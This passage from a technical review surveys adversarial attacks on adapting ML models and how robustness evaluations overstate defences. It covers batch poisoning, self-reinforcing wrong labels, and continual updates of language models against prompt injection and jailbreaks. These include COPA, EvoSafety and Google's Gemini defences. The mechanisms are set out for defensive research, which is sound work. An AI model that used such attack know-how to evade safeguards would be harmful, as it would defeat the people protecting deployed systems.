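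Ma and colleagues ran no attacks, and their trigger would probably detect them poorly. An attack often makes a model confidently wrong, which lowers the entropy. A single altered image also makes up only 0.5% of the running average. A vendor could use the trigger to decide when a camera needs to adapt to fog, but would need another signal to detect a new attack.

### Quantised models without a backward pass

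Quantised models run on integer code that provides no gradients. Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, adapt such models without changing any weights. Their method, QuAR, corrects the values in the last blocks of a vision transformer just before the network rounds them:

$$\hat x=(1-\lambda)x+\lambda\left[(x-\mu_t)\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}+\mu_s\right]$$

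$\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and spread of a channel on the original data, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are running estimates for the new images. Suppose a channel had a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, but fog changes these to 0.6 and 0.5. A value of 0.1 is now one spread below the mean, so the full correction would change it to −1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the method moves it halfway, to −0.45. This restores some of the detail that rounding would otherwise lose.

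On the Orin Nano, the corrected model took 7.1% longer than the unadapted one, and four methods that use backpropagation ran out of memory. QuAR raised an 8-bit model's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 54.4% to 60.4%, but this was measured on a TITAN RTX, a desktop graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

EmbodiTTA did run a backward pass on the same type of board, but Ma and colleagues used a ResNet-50 there, with batches of one or 16 images. Cha and colleagues, who reported the memory failures, used a large vision transformer and batches of 64. The methods that ran out of memory might well have run with a smaller batch.

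QuAR is cheap because it skips the backward pass. Like the Hailo-8L accelerator described earlier, it therefore produces no pixel gradients for PGD.

In *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021) lower a chip's voltage until it makes occasional arithmetic errors, which disrupt adversarial examples more than ordinary images. Comparing the output with that of an error-free run detected 77% of adversarial examples on one network and 90% on another, against attackers who know the original model. They also fine-tune the model briefly on the device with less than 0.6% of the training data, but the purpose is to recover clean accuracy. Since every chip makes different errors, an adversarial example computed on one chip may be less likely to work on another.

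### Which work ran where

| Study | On the device | Elsewhere | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Adversarial updates on a Jetson AGX Xavier and a Jetson Nano | Initial training, including the robust adapter | Seven with one type of pixel limit; six use the weights, one only queries |
| Sundaresha and Shanbhag | Complete training on a Jetson Xavier NX | Further comparisons on a server GPU | None, only natural corruptions |
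| Wang and colleagues | Detection on a Jetson Orin NX and a Xavier NX | All adversarial training | Three latency attacks that use gradients |
| Ma and colleagues | Adaptation on a Jetson Orin Nano | Initial training and tests with 64 images per batch | None, only natural changes |
| Cha and colleagues | Cost measurements on a Jetson Orin Nano | Main accuracy tests | None, only natural changes |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Low-voltage classification on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip | Simulation of the chip's errors | Ten, by attackers who know the original model |

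The Jetson boards in these studies are at the powerful end of edge hardware. Even the Jetson Nano has 4 GB of memory, about 4,000 times as much as the largest of the three typical microcontroller boards that Huckelberry and colleagues list. RobustDA's speed-up on the Nano is relevant to a vehicle or a large camera with a GPU, but a sensor with 1 MB of memory could not load the training software.

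## Can an attacker exploit the updating itself?

An attacker can exploit the updating whenever a model learns from data that outsiders can influence. In one experiment, an attacker who supplied 5% of the images in a batch could choose the model's answer for someone else's unaltered image more than 92% of the time. Nearly all such experiments run on a server, use ordinary classifiers that adapt to fog, blur or noise, and measure errors on images that nobody attacked. The effect of poisoned updates on adversarial robustness is therefore still mostly inferred.

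### Where one update is vulnerable

In test-time adaptation, a model updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. If a street camera adapts its sign reader to new weather this way, anyone who puts a sticker on a sign supplies part of its training data. The camera uses the model's own prediction as the label, and the sticker may already have made that prediction wrong. The training step then changes weights that the model uses for every sign. The new weights should be tested before the camera relies on them, but test-time adaptation usually skips this step.

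Updating the model on a vendor's server removes some of these weak points, because the vendor can pay people to check labels and can test the new model before release. But the images may still come from strangers, as some would in CAD.

### Images that change other images' results

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presented the first attack of this kind. The attacker knew the model's current weights and could see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. On ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions, 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 produced the wrong answer the attacker wanted in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 10 malicious images succeeded in about a quarter of trials, and 40 succeeded in 83% to 93%.

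The attack works mainly through batch normalisation, which rescales each value $z$ inside the network using the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of that value across the batch:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a batch contains ten images. Across nine of them, one such value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One of the nine shows a stop sign, and its value is 0.5. An attacker supplies the tenth image, whose value is 10. This raises the batch mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 3.1, so the stop sign's rescaled value drops from 0.5 to −0.16. A ReLU would then set it to zero, even though the attacker did not alter the stop sign image.

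One defence mixes the batch's statistics with fixed ones from the original training. With 60% of the weight on a training mean of 0 and variance of 1, the stop sign's value stays above zero, at 0.05. Wu and colleagues combined this mixture with an adversarially trained starting model, and 20 malicious images then succeeded about 20% of the time on ImageNet. The adversarially trained model also helped on its own, but 32 malicious images still succeeded in more than 70% of trials. Methods that handle each image separately avoid the problem, though they are usually less accurate.

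### How a wrong label reinforces itself

Unlike damage to the batch statistics, which ends with the batch, damage to the weights carries over to later images and can grow when the model assigns its own labels. Cross-entropy training raises the score of the labelled class in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is that class's probability, and lowers the score of every other class in proportion to that class's own probability. When the label is the model's own prediction, training therefore always raises the score of the class that already scores highest.

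Suppose a sticker makes a model read a 30 sign as "80" with 55% probability and as "30" with 45%. Each training step raises the score of the label it trains on and lowers the other score, both by half the other label's probability. One step with the correct label cuts the probability of "80" to 41%, which fixes the mistake. If the model trains on its own label, "80", three steps raise that probability to 66%, 73% and 78%. In a real network, the change also affects similar signs, which the model may then mislabel. If the device stores the picture and its wrong label for replay, later updates will repeat the error.

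Tent has a similar weakness because it makes predictions more confident, which strengthens whatever answer the model already leans towards. *R.I.P* (2024) presents a black-box attack, Reusing of Incorrect Predictions, that can make a continually adapting model collapse. A confidence threshold like RobustDA's would discard the sign read with 55% confidence but keep one that the model misreads with 97% confidence.

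### Attackers with less access

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier studies overstated the risk by giving the attacker too much access. Their attacker knows only the original weights, cannot see other users' images, and has to share the data stream with those users. To keep up with the changing model, the attacker trains a local model to imitate its outputs on the attacker's own images. This worked about as well as having access to the current weights.

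The table gives error rates on other users' heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Some attacks used images that left the model very uncertain, and others used images that it misclassified with high confidence. Without adaptation, the error rate was 43.8%.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Uncertain images | Confidently wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| EATA, which skips uncertain images | 18.0% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
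| SAR, which also filters images | 18.9% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA, which averages weights over time | 16.5% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID, which also averages weights | 16.4% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

Tent did much worse under attack than a model that never adapted. EATA's filter removed many of the images with uncertain predictions but kept those with confident, wrong predictions. Weight averaging was the most robust, because a single update barely changes the average.

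Older attacks did less damage under these rules. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reported that a small share of poisoned inputs significantly reduced performance. When Su and colleagues adapted that attack, it raised Tent's error to 33.8% but hardly affected CoTTA.

### Attacks that leave most answers alone

An operator might notice a broad rise in errors, or a model that suddenly gives every image the same answer. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack designed to avoid both. It misdirects only images that carry a chosen mark, such as a small patch, and keeps the distribution of all other answers close to normal. The attacker knows the original model but not the adaptation method or other users' images, and can change each pixel by up to 16/255.

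Across five adaptation methods, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 79% to 96% of marked images on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 88% to 97% on corrupted ImageNet. Filtering out images the model was uncertain about failed because it was more certain about the attacker's images than about ordinary ones. Replacing the batch mean with the median, which a few extreme values affect less, still left the attack with a success rate of about 80%. Weight averaging cut the rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack raised it to 41%.

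That last result makes weight averaging look less safe than it did from the CoTTA figures above. Su and colleagues measured general damage, whereas a targeted attack needs to change only a few answers. The attack requires the attacker's images and the marked ones to be in the same batch, which is realistic for a shared cloud service but impossible for a camera that adapts alone, one image at a time. To attack that camera, someone would have to put altered objects in front of it repeatedly and rely on the damage persisting in the weights.

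### Poisoned data in labelled updates

Labels don't prevent an attack if the attacker can change the training set. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, tested this on three continual-learning methods that learned ten classes one at a time. The attacker controlled all the training data for one stage, as a malicious employee or someone with access to the database might. The attacker mainly aimed to stop the model from learning a new class, but the model often forgot old classes as a side effect. Kluss and Bunzel call the two effects together "catastrophic learning".

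Wrong labels did a lot of damage. If the model first sees handwritten 2s labeled "9", it has trouble when the real 9s arrive. This attack lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 62 points on MNIST and up to 40 points on CIFAR-10. Giving one class the images of another increased forgetting on CIFAR-10 by up to about 25 points. These were losses of clean accuracy, and the models had no adversarial training.

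Other attacks changed the images' pixels but not their labels, using knowledge of the model and its learning method. Altering a new class's images left accuracy on that class near zero in many cases. Altering an earlier class's images to reduce accuracy on a later class was unreliable and sometimes increased it.

The pixel changes are probably not as hard to see as Kluss and Bunzel say. They allowed an $\ell_2$ change of 6, twelve times the 0.5 limit in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to change every colour value by about 28 levels out of 255.

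They also argue that an attack on a future class is hard to detect in the current update, but their results suggest otherwise. In one such attack, accuracy on the poisoned class itself fell by up to 70%. A model that has learned to label 2s as 9s will also misclassify real 2s immediately. A small set of correctly labelled test images could expose both problems before the next class arrives, but they tested no defences.

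### What one opened device gives away

An attacker who can read the model on their own device can run white-box attacks on it after every update and reuse the results on identical devices, so they may not need to poison the updates.

*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training stopped 0% of attacks in this setting. An image that fools one copy of a model will also fool an identical copy, even if the model was adversarially trained, but the training can still make such an image harder to find.

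The VeilNN defence gives each device a model with slightly different weights and structure. At moderate strength, it stopped 49% of attacks on average and changed ordinary accuracy by about 3%. Adversarial images made on one altered copy fooled the others 45.5% of the time, but those made on the vendor's original model fooled the altered copies 80.0% of the time, so the original has to stay secret. Retraining each copy with different settings stopped only 30% to 44% of attacks, so devices whose models become different through their own updates probably wouldn't gain much protection from those differences.

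A device's model can also help someone attack the model on the vendor's server. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) measured this in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, using ordinary image classifiers and pixel changes of up to 8/255. Their relative fooling rate is the accuracy the server model loses to adversarial examples made on the device model, divided by the accuracy it loses to examples made on the server model itself. If PGD on the server model lowers accuracy by 90 points and examples from the device model lower it by 63, the rate is 0.7.

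These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet50 on the server. The last two columns are for a separate attack that combines the device model with up to 4,000 queries to the server per image.

| Model on the device | Relative fooling rate, PGD | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | 1.00 | 14 | 100% |
| Copy with about half the weights removed | 1.00 | 15 | 100% |
| ResNet18 trained to imitate the server model | 0.70 | 752 | 85% |
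| MobileNetV2 trained separately | 0.72 | 656 | 87% |
| SqueezeNet trained separately | 0.45 | 1,508 | 67% |
| None | – | 3,047 | 28% |

The 8-bit copy is the most worrying case, because converting a server-trained model to 8 bits is an efficient way to send out an update. Costa and Pinto found that attacks transferred poorly in the opposite direction, from 32-bit networks to their 8-bit versions. They used much smaller networks, so vendors should measure transfer for their own models.

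In tests on two commercial services, attacks succeeded nearly every time against Amazon's SageMaker Edge because its device models were functionally identical to the server models. With Google's AutoML, the device model gave little or no advantage, partly because the server accepted only whole-number pixel values, so small changes were rounded away.

Hong and colleagues propose fine-tuning the device model to make it less similar to the server model. This cut the transfer of attacks between the two models by 50% to 80%, and attackers needed 2 to 10 times as many queries. A vendor would presumably have to repeat the fine-tuning with every update.

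### Safeguards before accepting an update

A trusted validation set contains correctly labelled images that outsiders cannot change. The vendor can use this set to check clean accuracy, run fresh attacks and count negative flips before accepting an update. Pan tested a similar check against accidental collapse, but using it against hostile updates is only a proposal in the work described here. The check could catch the wrong labels in *Catastrophic Learning*, but it would probably miss a hidden mark that none of the validation images carry. It could also miss gradual damage. With 1,000 images and robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a one-point loss can look like noise. Ten such losses add up to ten points, so the vendor should compare each update with the original model as well as the previous version.

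Researchers have tested soft limits on weight change, mainly weight averaging, against hostile updates. In the results above, averaging works well against general damage but less well against a targeted attack that takes the averaging into account. Another proposal, a hard cap on how far the weights can move, would slow both an attacker and useful learning.

Rollback means returning the model to an earlier version after a bad update. Su and colleagues tested a partial form that repeatedly resets randomly chosen weights to their original values, and they consider it promising. The resets happen whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. If each step resets 1% of the weights, about 63% will have been reset at least once after 100 steps. Full rollback after a detected attack has only been proposed here. The device would have to keep the old weights and delete any poisoned images it had saved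 for replay. Kluss and Bunzel suggest studying whether unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, could undo a poisoned stage.

Central review would keep one device's bad data from reaching the others until the vendor has tested the result, but in this work it is only a proposed defense against hostile updates. The alternative is to let each device adapt by itself within a federated system, and *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) warns that this kind of online learning without labels gives attackers new openings. During central review, the fleet remains exposed to the attack that prompted the update. If the reviewers miss something, every device receives the same bad model, so a vendor would be wise to send each update to a small group of devices first.

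## Do incremental updates keep pace with new attack methods?

There is no good evidence yet that incremental updates keep pace with new attack methods. A deployed model can learn to resist an attack it wasn't originally trained on, sometimes within hours, but researchers have nearly always picked that attack from older publications. Some also test the update on adversarial examples made for an earlier model, which are easier to withstand than examples made for the updated model. When other groups tested defences that change during use with attacks that accounted for those changes, much of the claimed robustness disappeared.

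### What would count as keeping pace

The quantity to measure is the delay between a new attack's appearance and the day the deployed models withstand it. It has several parts:

$$T=T_{\text{notice}}+T_{\text{reproduce}}+T_{\text{train}}+T_{\text{test}}+T_{\text{deliver}}$$

Suppose a camera maker notices an attack three days after its publication and needs two more days to get it working. Training takes 3.35 hours, as the last update did in Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sequence. Testing takes a day, and a cautious release to the whole fleet takes eight. The total is about 14 days, of which training is 1%. Full worst-case retraining, at 61 hours, would raise the total to about 16.5 days. With these invented figures, the incremental update shortens the exposure by only a seventh. It would save far more time on a slow device that has to do its own training.

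A fast update must also preserve the model's robustness to old attacks and its clean accuracy, as Dai and colleagues require in their position paper. A realistic test must use an attack that the update method's designers had not seen during development, because nobody can tune a method for an attack that doesn't exist yet. The testers must also run the attack afresh against the updated model, as a real attacker would.

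A new attack can also combine old ones, for example by warping an image and then shifting its colours. The position paper suggests that in security-critical applications, testing against combined attacks, or against the worst of several, may be more realistic than taking an average. Union accuracy doesn't cover combined attacks.

### Old attacks in a chosen order

Dai and colleagues motivate regularised continual robust training with the example of a company that has already deployed its model when a research group publishes a new type of attack. The new attack in their example is a spatial one from 2018, seven years before their paper. Their experiments likewise treat StAdv, from 2018, and ReColor, from 2019, as new attacks.

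These tests do meet the second condition, because the attacks targeted the updated weights. They show that a network can learn to resist a different kind of alteration in a few hours on a server and keep most of its earlier robustness. They don't show whether the method would work as well on an attack its designers had never seen.

Researchers who know all four attacks in advance can choose a learning rate, number of passes and penalty strength that suit them, even without meaning to, and this advantage is hard to detect afterwards. Penalty strength alone seems to have a large effect on resistance to StAdv. Researchers also have working code for an old attack and an agreed limit on its size, whereas a vendor may first see a new attack as a few odd photographs.

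The order in which attacks arrive also affects accuracy. Dai and colleagues tried two of the 24 possible orders for four attacks. With replay and the penalty, the final union accuracy differed between the two orders by about three points on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNette. The position paper had warned that testing on a fixed sequence can favour one algorithm over another and ignores how long each update takes. It called for a standard benchmark to address both problems.

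The other image studies answer this question even less fully. AIR's main sequences switch between PGD and FGSM, two old attacks that search the same set of alterations. RobustDA changes the surroundings but keeps the attacker's limits fixed. CAD does move to new kinds of alteration, but it always attacks the original model. Its reported levelling-off is based on simulated noise and four attacks related to the first one it learned.

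### Why stored adversarial examples flatter an updated model

An adversarial example is tailored to the weights of the model it was made for. After an update changes those weights, the example may fail even though a slightly different alteration of the same input would succeed.

For example, the stop-sign classifier from the first section computes $4x_1-3x_2$, and PGD fooled it by changing a picture's pixels from (0.50, 0.60) to (0.47, 0.63), which scores −0.01. Suppose the picture also has a third pixel with the value 0.03, which PGD left unchanged because the classifier ignores it. If an update gives that pixel a weight of 1, the stored adversarial example scores −0.01 + 0.03 = 0.02, and the classifier answers "stop sign" again. But a new attack on the updated classifier can also lower the third pixel to zero, within the same limit of 0.03, which returns the score to −0.01.

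Accuracy on stored adversarial examples is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and the true figure can be much lower. Stored examples are still useful for spotting forgetting, because a model that fails on an example it used to classify correctly has certainly lost some robustness.

The stored set can be even easier because AutoAttack's code, by default, returns the original image when the attack fails or the model had already misclassified it (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*). If the old model withstands attacks on 54% of the images, more than half of the stored "adversarial" set is unaltered.

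SODEF is a defence that adds a stabilising layer to a robust classifier. The classifier alone had 53.9% robust accuracy. SODEF had 60.9% against images that AutoAttack had produced for the classifier alone, an apparent gain of seven points. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% when the test used the most damaging alteration of every image, including images that had not fooled the classifier. Saving the most damaging alteration of every image is therefore a better way to store examples for testing updates.

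### Attackers who anticipate the update

Some defences update the model on the images they are about to classify. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) treat this as a game in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*. The attacker alters a batch of images, the defender trains on the altered batch, and a referee then tests the new model on the same batch. The attacker knows the training procedure but not the random numbers it will use.

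Attacking such a defence is awkward, because every change to the images also changes the model. A simple attacker runs the defence at home, attacks the resulting model and repeats the process. But images that fool one model may fail against the next, which has trained on them. Chen and colleagues therefore attack all the models produced so far:

$$V^{(i)}=\arg\max_{V'}\ \frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i}L\big(F^{(j)},V'\big)$$

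$F^{(0)}$ is the original model, and each later $F^{(j)}$ is the model the defence produces from the previous attacked batch. $V'$ ranges over the permitted alterations of the batch. Images that fool all of these models have a good chance of fooling the next one. In the end, the attacker keeps the batch that did the most damage to the model trained on it.

The CIFAR-10 tests used $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. The last two columns compare AutoAttack images made for an unadapted model with the most damaging attack Chen and colleagues tried.

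| Defence | No updating | AutoAttack on unadapted model | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary model | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained model | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, most robust starting model | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% |
| DANN, ordinary model | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining with fresh randomness | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

RMC comes closest to an online update. For each image it receives, it fine-tunes the model on the most similar stored adversarial examples and keeps the new weights for the next image. An adversarially trained model updated this way ended up less robust than one left unchanged.

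DENT makes predictions more confident by adjusting the normalisation layers, much as Tent does, and restarts from the original weights each time. Running AutoAttack directly on the adapting model gave 78.8%, an apparent gain of more than 20 points, but the real difference across seven starting models ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. All these tests presented the images in their natural order. An attacker who could collect images and choose their order broke DENT completely.

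Even an attack designed for an update can be too weak to reveal how vulnerable a defense is. DANN retrains on each attacked batch so that altered and ordinary images produce similar features. Its accuracy was 54.0% under the simple attack on the latest model, but 5.5% under the attack on all previous models. An even stronger attack might lower some of the other figures.

The last row shows the encouraging result. After receiving the batch, the defender adversarially trains a new model from scratch with fresh random numbers. The attacker prepared for this by attacking ten similar models at once, yet the new model was almost nine points more robust than a fixed one. But this defense requires full retraining for every batch, which takes much more computation than an incremental update. The benefit also depends on keeping the new weights secret, so an attacker who can read them from a camera's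 memory would probably remove most of it.

### Nine defences, measured again

Croce and colleagues examined nine published defences that adjust either the image or the model's internal values during classification. Unlike incremental updates, most of these adjustments last for only one image. But they pose the same problem for testers, because a standard attack doesn't account for changes in the target. The table gives CIFAR-10 robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the whole defence, and its last column shows how much longer classification takes.

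| Defence | Reported | Measured again | Same model without it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| HD | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal by self-supervision | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ATLD+ | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
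| Online purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Denoising purification | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Four of the five defences built on an already robust model made it worse, and the fifth did not improve it. The other four defences added some robustness to a weak model, but ordinary adversarial training would have added more. Several of the nine would also need too much computation for a small device. For example, if a camera normally classifies an image in 10 milliseconds, doing so with online purification would take more than five seconds.

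Anti-adversaries is a useful warning for devices that learn from their own predictions. Its defense changes each image to make the model more confident in its existing prediction. This flattens the loss, so attacks that follow the loss stop making progress, but it can't correct a wrong prediction. RayS, an attack that uses only the final label, reduced the defended and undefended models to the same accuracy of 66.6%.

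The new measurements also have weaknesses. HD had no public code, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own version. They had to guess some settings for closed-loop control, and the 34.5% listed as "reported" for that method is their reproduction of a published 50%, for a smaller limit of 2/255. They ran the self-supervised method on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened it. Still, except for closed-loop control, their versions roughly matched the published results under the original attacks.

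Croce and colleagues thank the defences' developers for answering questions during the study, but don't say whether the developers accepted the lower figures. At least one group, the developers of anti-adversaries, had already noted that attacks made on the undefended model get around their defence.

### Have newer defences held up?

Later work shows the same pattern, though mostly for defences that clean up the image rather than update the model. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attack too. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that DiffPure's developers claimed 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but that a later evaluation measured 45.83%.

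*Keep It Real* (2025) shows why such figures take so long to establish. It ran 100 steps of PGD through the whole of a diffusion-based defence, using 64 images that the defence had classified correctly. The estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. The test took two days on two A100 data-centre GPUs, and an earlier attempt at a less compute-intensive attack had used about 2,000 GPU hours. The defence's randomness also makes it misclassify some images by chance, so an attack can look more successful than it is.

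DDeR builds on CLIP, an image-and-text model. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that test-time counterattack, a 2025 defence for CLIP, has limited robustness under 100-step PGD. *ATAC* (2025) presents a competing defence, along with attacks designed specifically against it. One of these attacks triggers the defence's correction step and then steers the result towards a wrong answer. Both defences lost robust accuracy under attacks tailored to them.

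SAFER, a method for models that adapt during use, combines predictions from several altered views of each image. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests it against attacks made in advance on a separate model. Plain Tent kept only 4.98% accuracy under PGD and 2.69% under AutoAttack, while SAFER did much better. The paper's claim covers only these transferred attacks, and it leaves defending against an attacker who knows the whole defence as an open problem.

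### A spam filter that retrains on detected attacks

Spammers change their wording to get past filters, so spam is a more natural test of repeated updating than altered photographs. elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024) built a filter that collects suspected adversarial emails and trains on them in regular sessions, described in *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*. They tested it on the Enron email collection, using a server and no edge hardware.

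The attack, TextFooler, replaces words with near-synonyms until the filter changes its answer. It needs only the filter's responses, not its weights. The filter classified 98.07% of unaltered test emails correctly but had 69.70% accuracy on the attacked test set. elShehaby and colleagues then ran three training sessions in two ways:

| Training | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 |
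|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.5% | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.0% |

Elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to weights that mattered for the old data. Its usual penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2,$$

where $\theta_i^{*}$ is a weight's old value and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old answers depend on it. Moving a weight with $F_i=10$ by 0.1 costs as much as moving one with $F_i=0.1$ by 1.

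The penalty kept accuracy on the original training emails at about 99.6%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 97.8% at worst. Under attack, however, fine-tuning was about eight points more accurate. The published averages and standard deviations, from five runs each, suggest that this difference is significant, although elShehaby and colleagues call it insignificant because, they say, the confidence intervals mostly overlap. After the third session, the 95% intervals are roughly 94.8–97.9% for fine-tuning and 86.5–89.5% for the penalty. The intervals don't overlap after the first or second session either.

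Nearly all the improvement came in the first session, as one would expect when every session contains the same attack. The altered emails targeted the original filter, and elShehaby and colleagues don't describe running TextFooler again on the retrained one. A spammer would look for other synonyms or change tactics. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which adding words and substituting them both damaged filters significantly, while obfuscation and word-boundary tricks had limited effects. The retrained filter's resistance to added words is unknown.

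The collection step is also difficult. On a test set with equal numbers of altered and ordinary emails, the detector caught all the altered ones and wrongly flagged 7% of the rest. At those rates, if only 100 of 10,000 real emails were altered, the detector would flag those 100 and about 690 ordinary ones, so 87% of the material for the next training session would not be adversarial. Someone would still have to decide whether each flagged email is spam.

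Collecting attacks offline cut the time the filter needed to classify 10,000 emails from 41.7 seconds to 12.6, but the experiment did not measure how long it took to repair the filter after a new kind of spam appeared.

### Prompt injections, one variant at a time

Language models face a similar problem with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model processes. In *COPA*, Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) updated an 8-billion-weight Llama model against nine variants of this attack, one after another. They trained on an A100 GPU rather than an edge device. Each update took 30 training steps and changed only a low-rank adapter, while the base model stayed frozen.

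For each attacking prompt, the model writes several answers, and an automatic judge gives each a reward of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. Training compares every reward $r_i$ with the average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of its group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If three of four answers are safe, each safe one gets +0.58 and the unsafe one gets −1.73, so training discourages the rare failure more strongly than it reinforces any one safe answer. If all four are safe, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

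To limit forgetting, COPA keeps 60 old examples, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. It most often replays the examples where the model gives the safe answer only slightly more probability than the unsafe one. With the simplest setting, it replays an example with a log-probability margin of 0 about seven times as often as one with a margin of 2. COPA recomputes the margins before each new variant, since the model may have started to forget.

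COPA ended with an attack success rate of 3.5%, compared with 10.4% for LlamaGuard, the best competing defence, and 22.1% for SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer safe answers. COPA's defence success rate against old attack variants was on average 2.8 points higher at the end than right after the model had learned them, so there was no net forgetting. On two other language models, the worst change was a loss of 5.2 points. Replaying old examples at random raised the attack success rate to 16.3%.

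Averaged over every stage and every variant seen by that stage, the defence succeeded 85% of the time, so about 15% of attacks got through while the updates were under way. For a system that has to stay in service, this average matters more than the final 3.5%.

Sood and colleagues held six other variants out of training, which makes their COPA study a better test of unfamiliar attacks than most of the image studies. But all 15 variants came from one benchmark, CyberSecEval, and the nine used for training were arranged by increasing complexity. Sood and colleagues also tried two attacks that use gradients to search for effective wording. These succeeded 74% of the time against the undefended model and less than 6% of the time against COPA. However, they assumed an attacker who sees only the model's inputs and develops attacks on a substitute model, and they did not repeat the search against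 each updated model. They also reported no update times.

### Adding attacks to a memory

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSafety, which leaves the protected language model unchanged. A smaller model with 3 billion weights reads each prompt along with the two most similar attacks from a memory of past ones, then writes a short warning to place before the prompt. In "Steer" mode the warning guides the protected model towards a safe answer, and in "Guard" mode it is used to block the prompt.

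An update can therefore be made just by adding text to the memory. Doing so reduced the success rate of Jailbreak-R1, an attack method absent from training, from 14.8% to 4.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 21.7% to 19.9% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper's main text does not rule out that the added prompts were also the test prompts, in which case the result would mean little.

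The more relevant experiment continued the defence model's training on attack methods that had been set aside. These are the attack success rates in Steer mode:

| Protected model | Attacks | Before | After training | With memory update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | New | 6.2% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 8 billion weights | New | 3.6% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 70 billion weights | New | 12.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
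| 4 billion weights | Earlier | 13.3% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| 8 billion weights | Earlier | 2.4% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 70 billion weights | Earlier | 3.8% | 3.6% | 3.3% |

The defence learned the new methods with almost no forgetting, and accuracy on ordinary reasoning questions did not fall. In Guard mode, fewer than 0.1% of new attacks got through with both kinds of update.

EvoSafety also trains an attacker and a defender in alternating rounds, which is closer to an arms race than training against a fixed list of attacks. However, the same research group controls both sides, and the main defence tests use prompts that had already succeeded against the protected model. An attacker who kept querying the updated system could search for prompts that evade the new warnings.

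Training EvoSafety took 16 H100 data-centre GPUs. A phone might be able to run a compressed 3-billion-weight model and download additions to its memory. Such an update would take unusually little compute, but EvoSafety does not test it on a phone.

### Hardening a model already in service

Developers of deployed models are best placed to measure the whole delay between an attack and its fix, because they know when the attack appeared and when the fix went out. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a partial view of Google's work to defend its language model, Gemini 2.0. It covers eight defences and three automated attacks, with each attack run both with and without adapting to the defence.

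The adaptive attack text, optimised on the defended model, worked at least as well as text optimised on the undefended model in 16 of the 24 combinations. It did worse in the other eight, perhaps because the defence made the search harder. A developer should therefore run both kinds of attack after an update and judge the defence by the one that works better. This comparison shows how far a defence can be trusted at one moment, but not how quickly successive updates restored protection.

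### How the experiments compare with the standard

| Work | Were the attacks new to the designers? | Fresh attacks on the updated model? | What was timed? |
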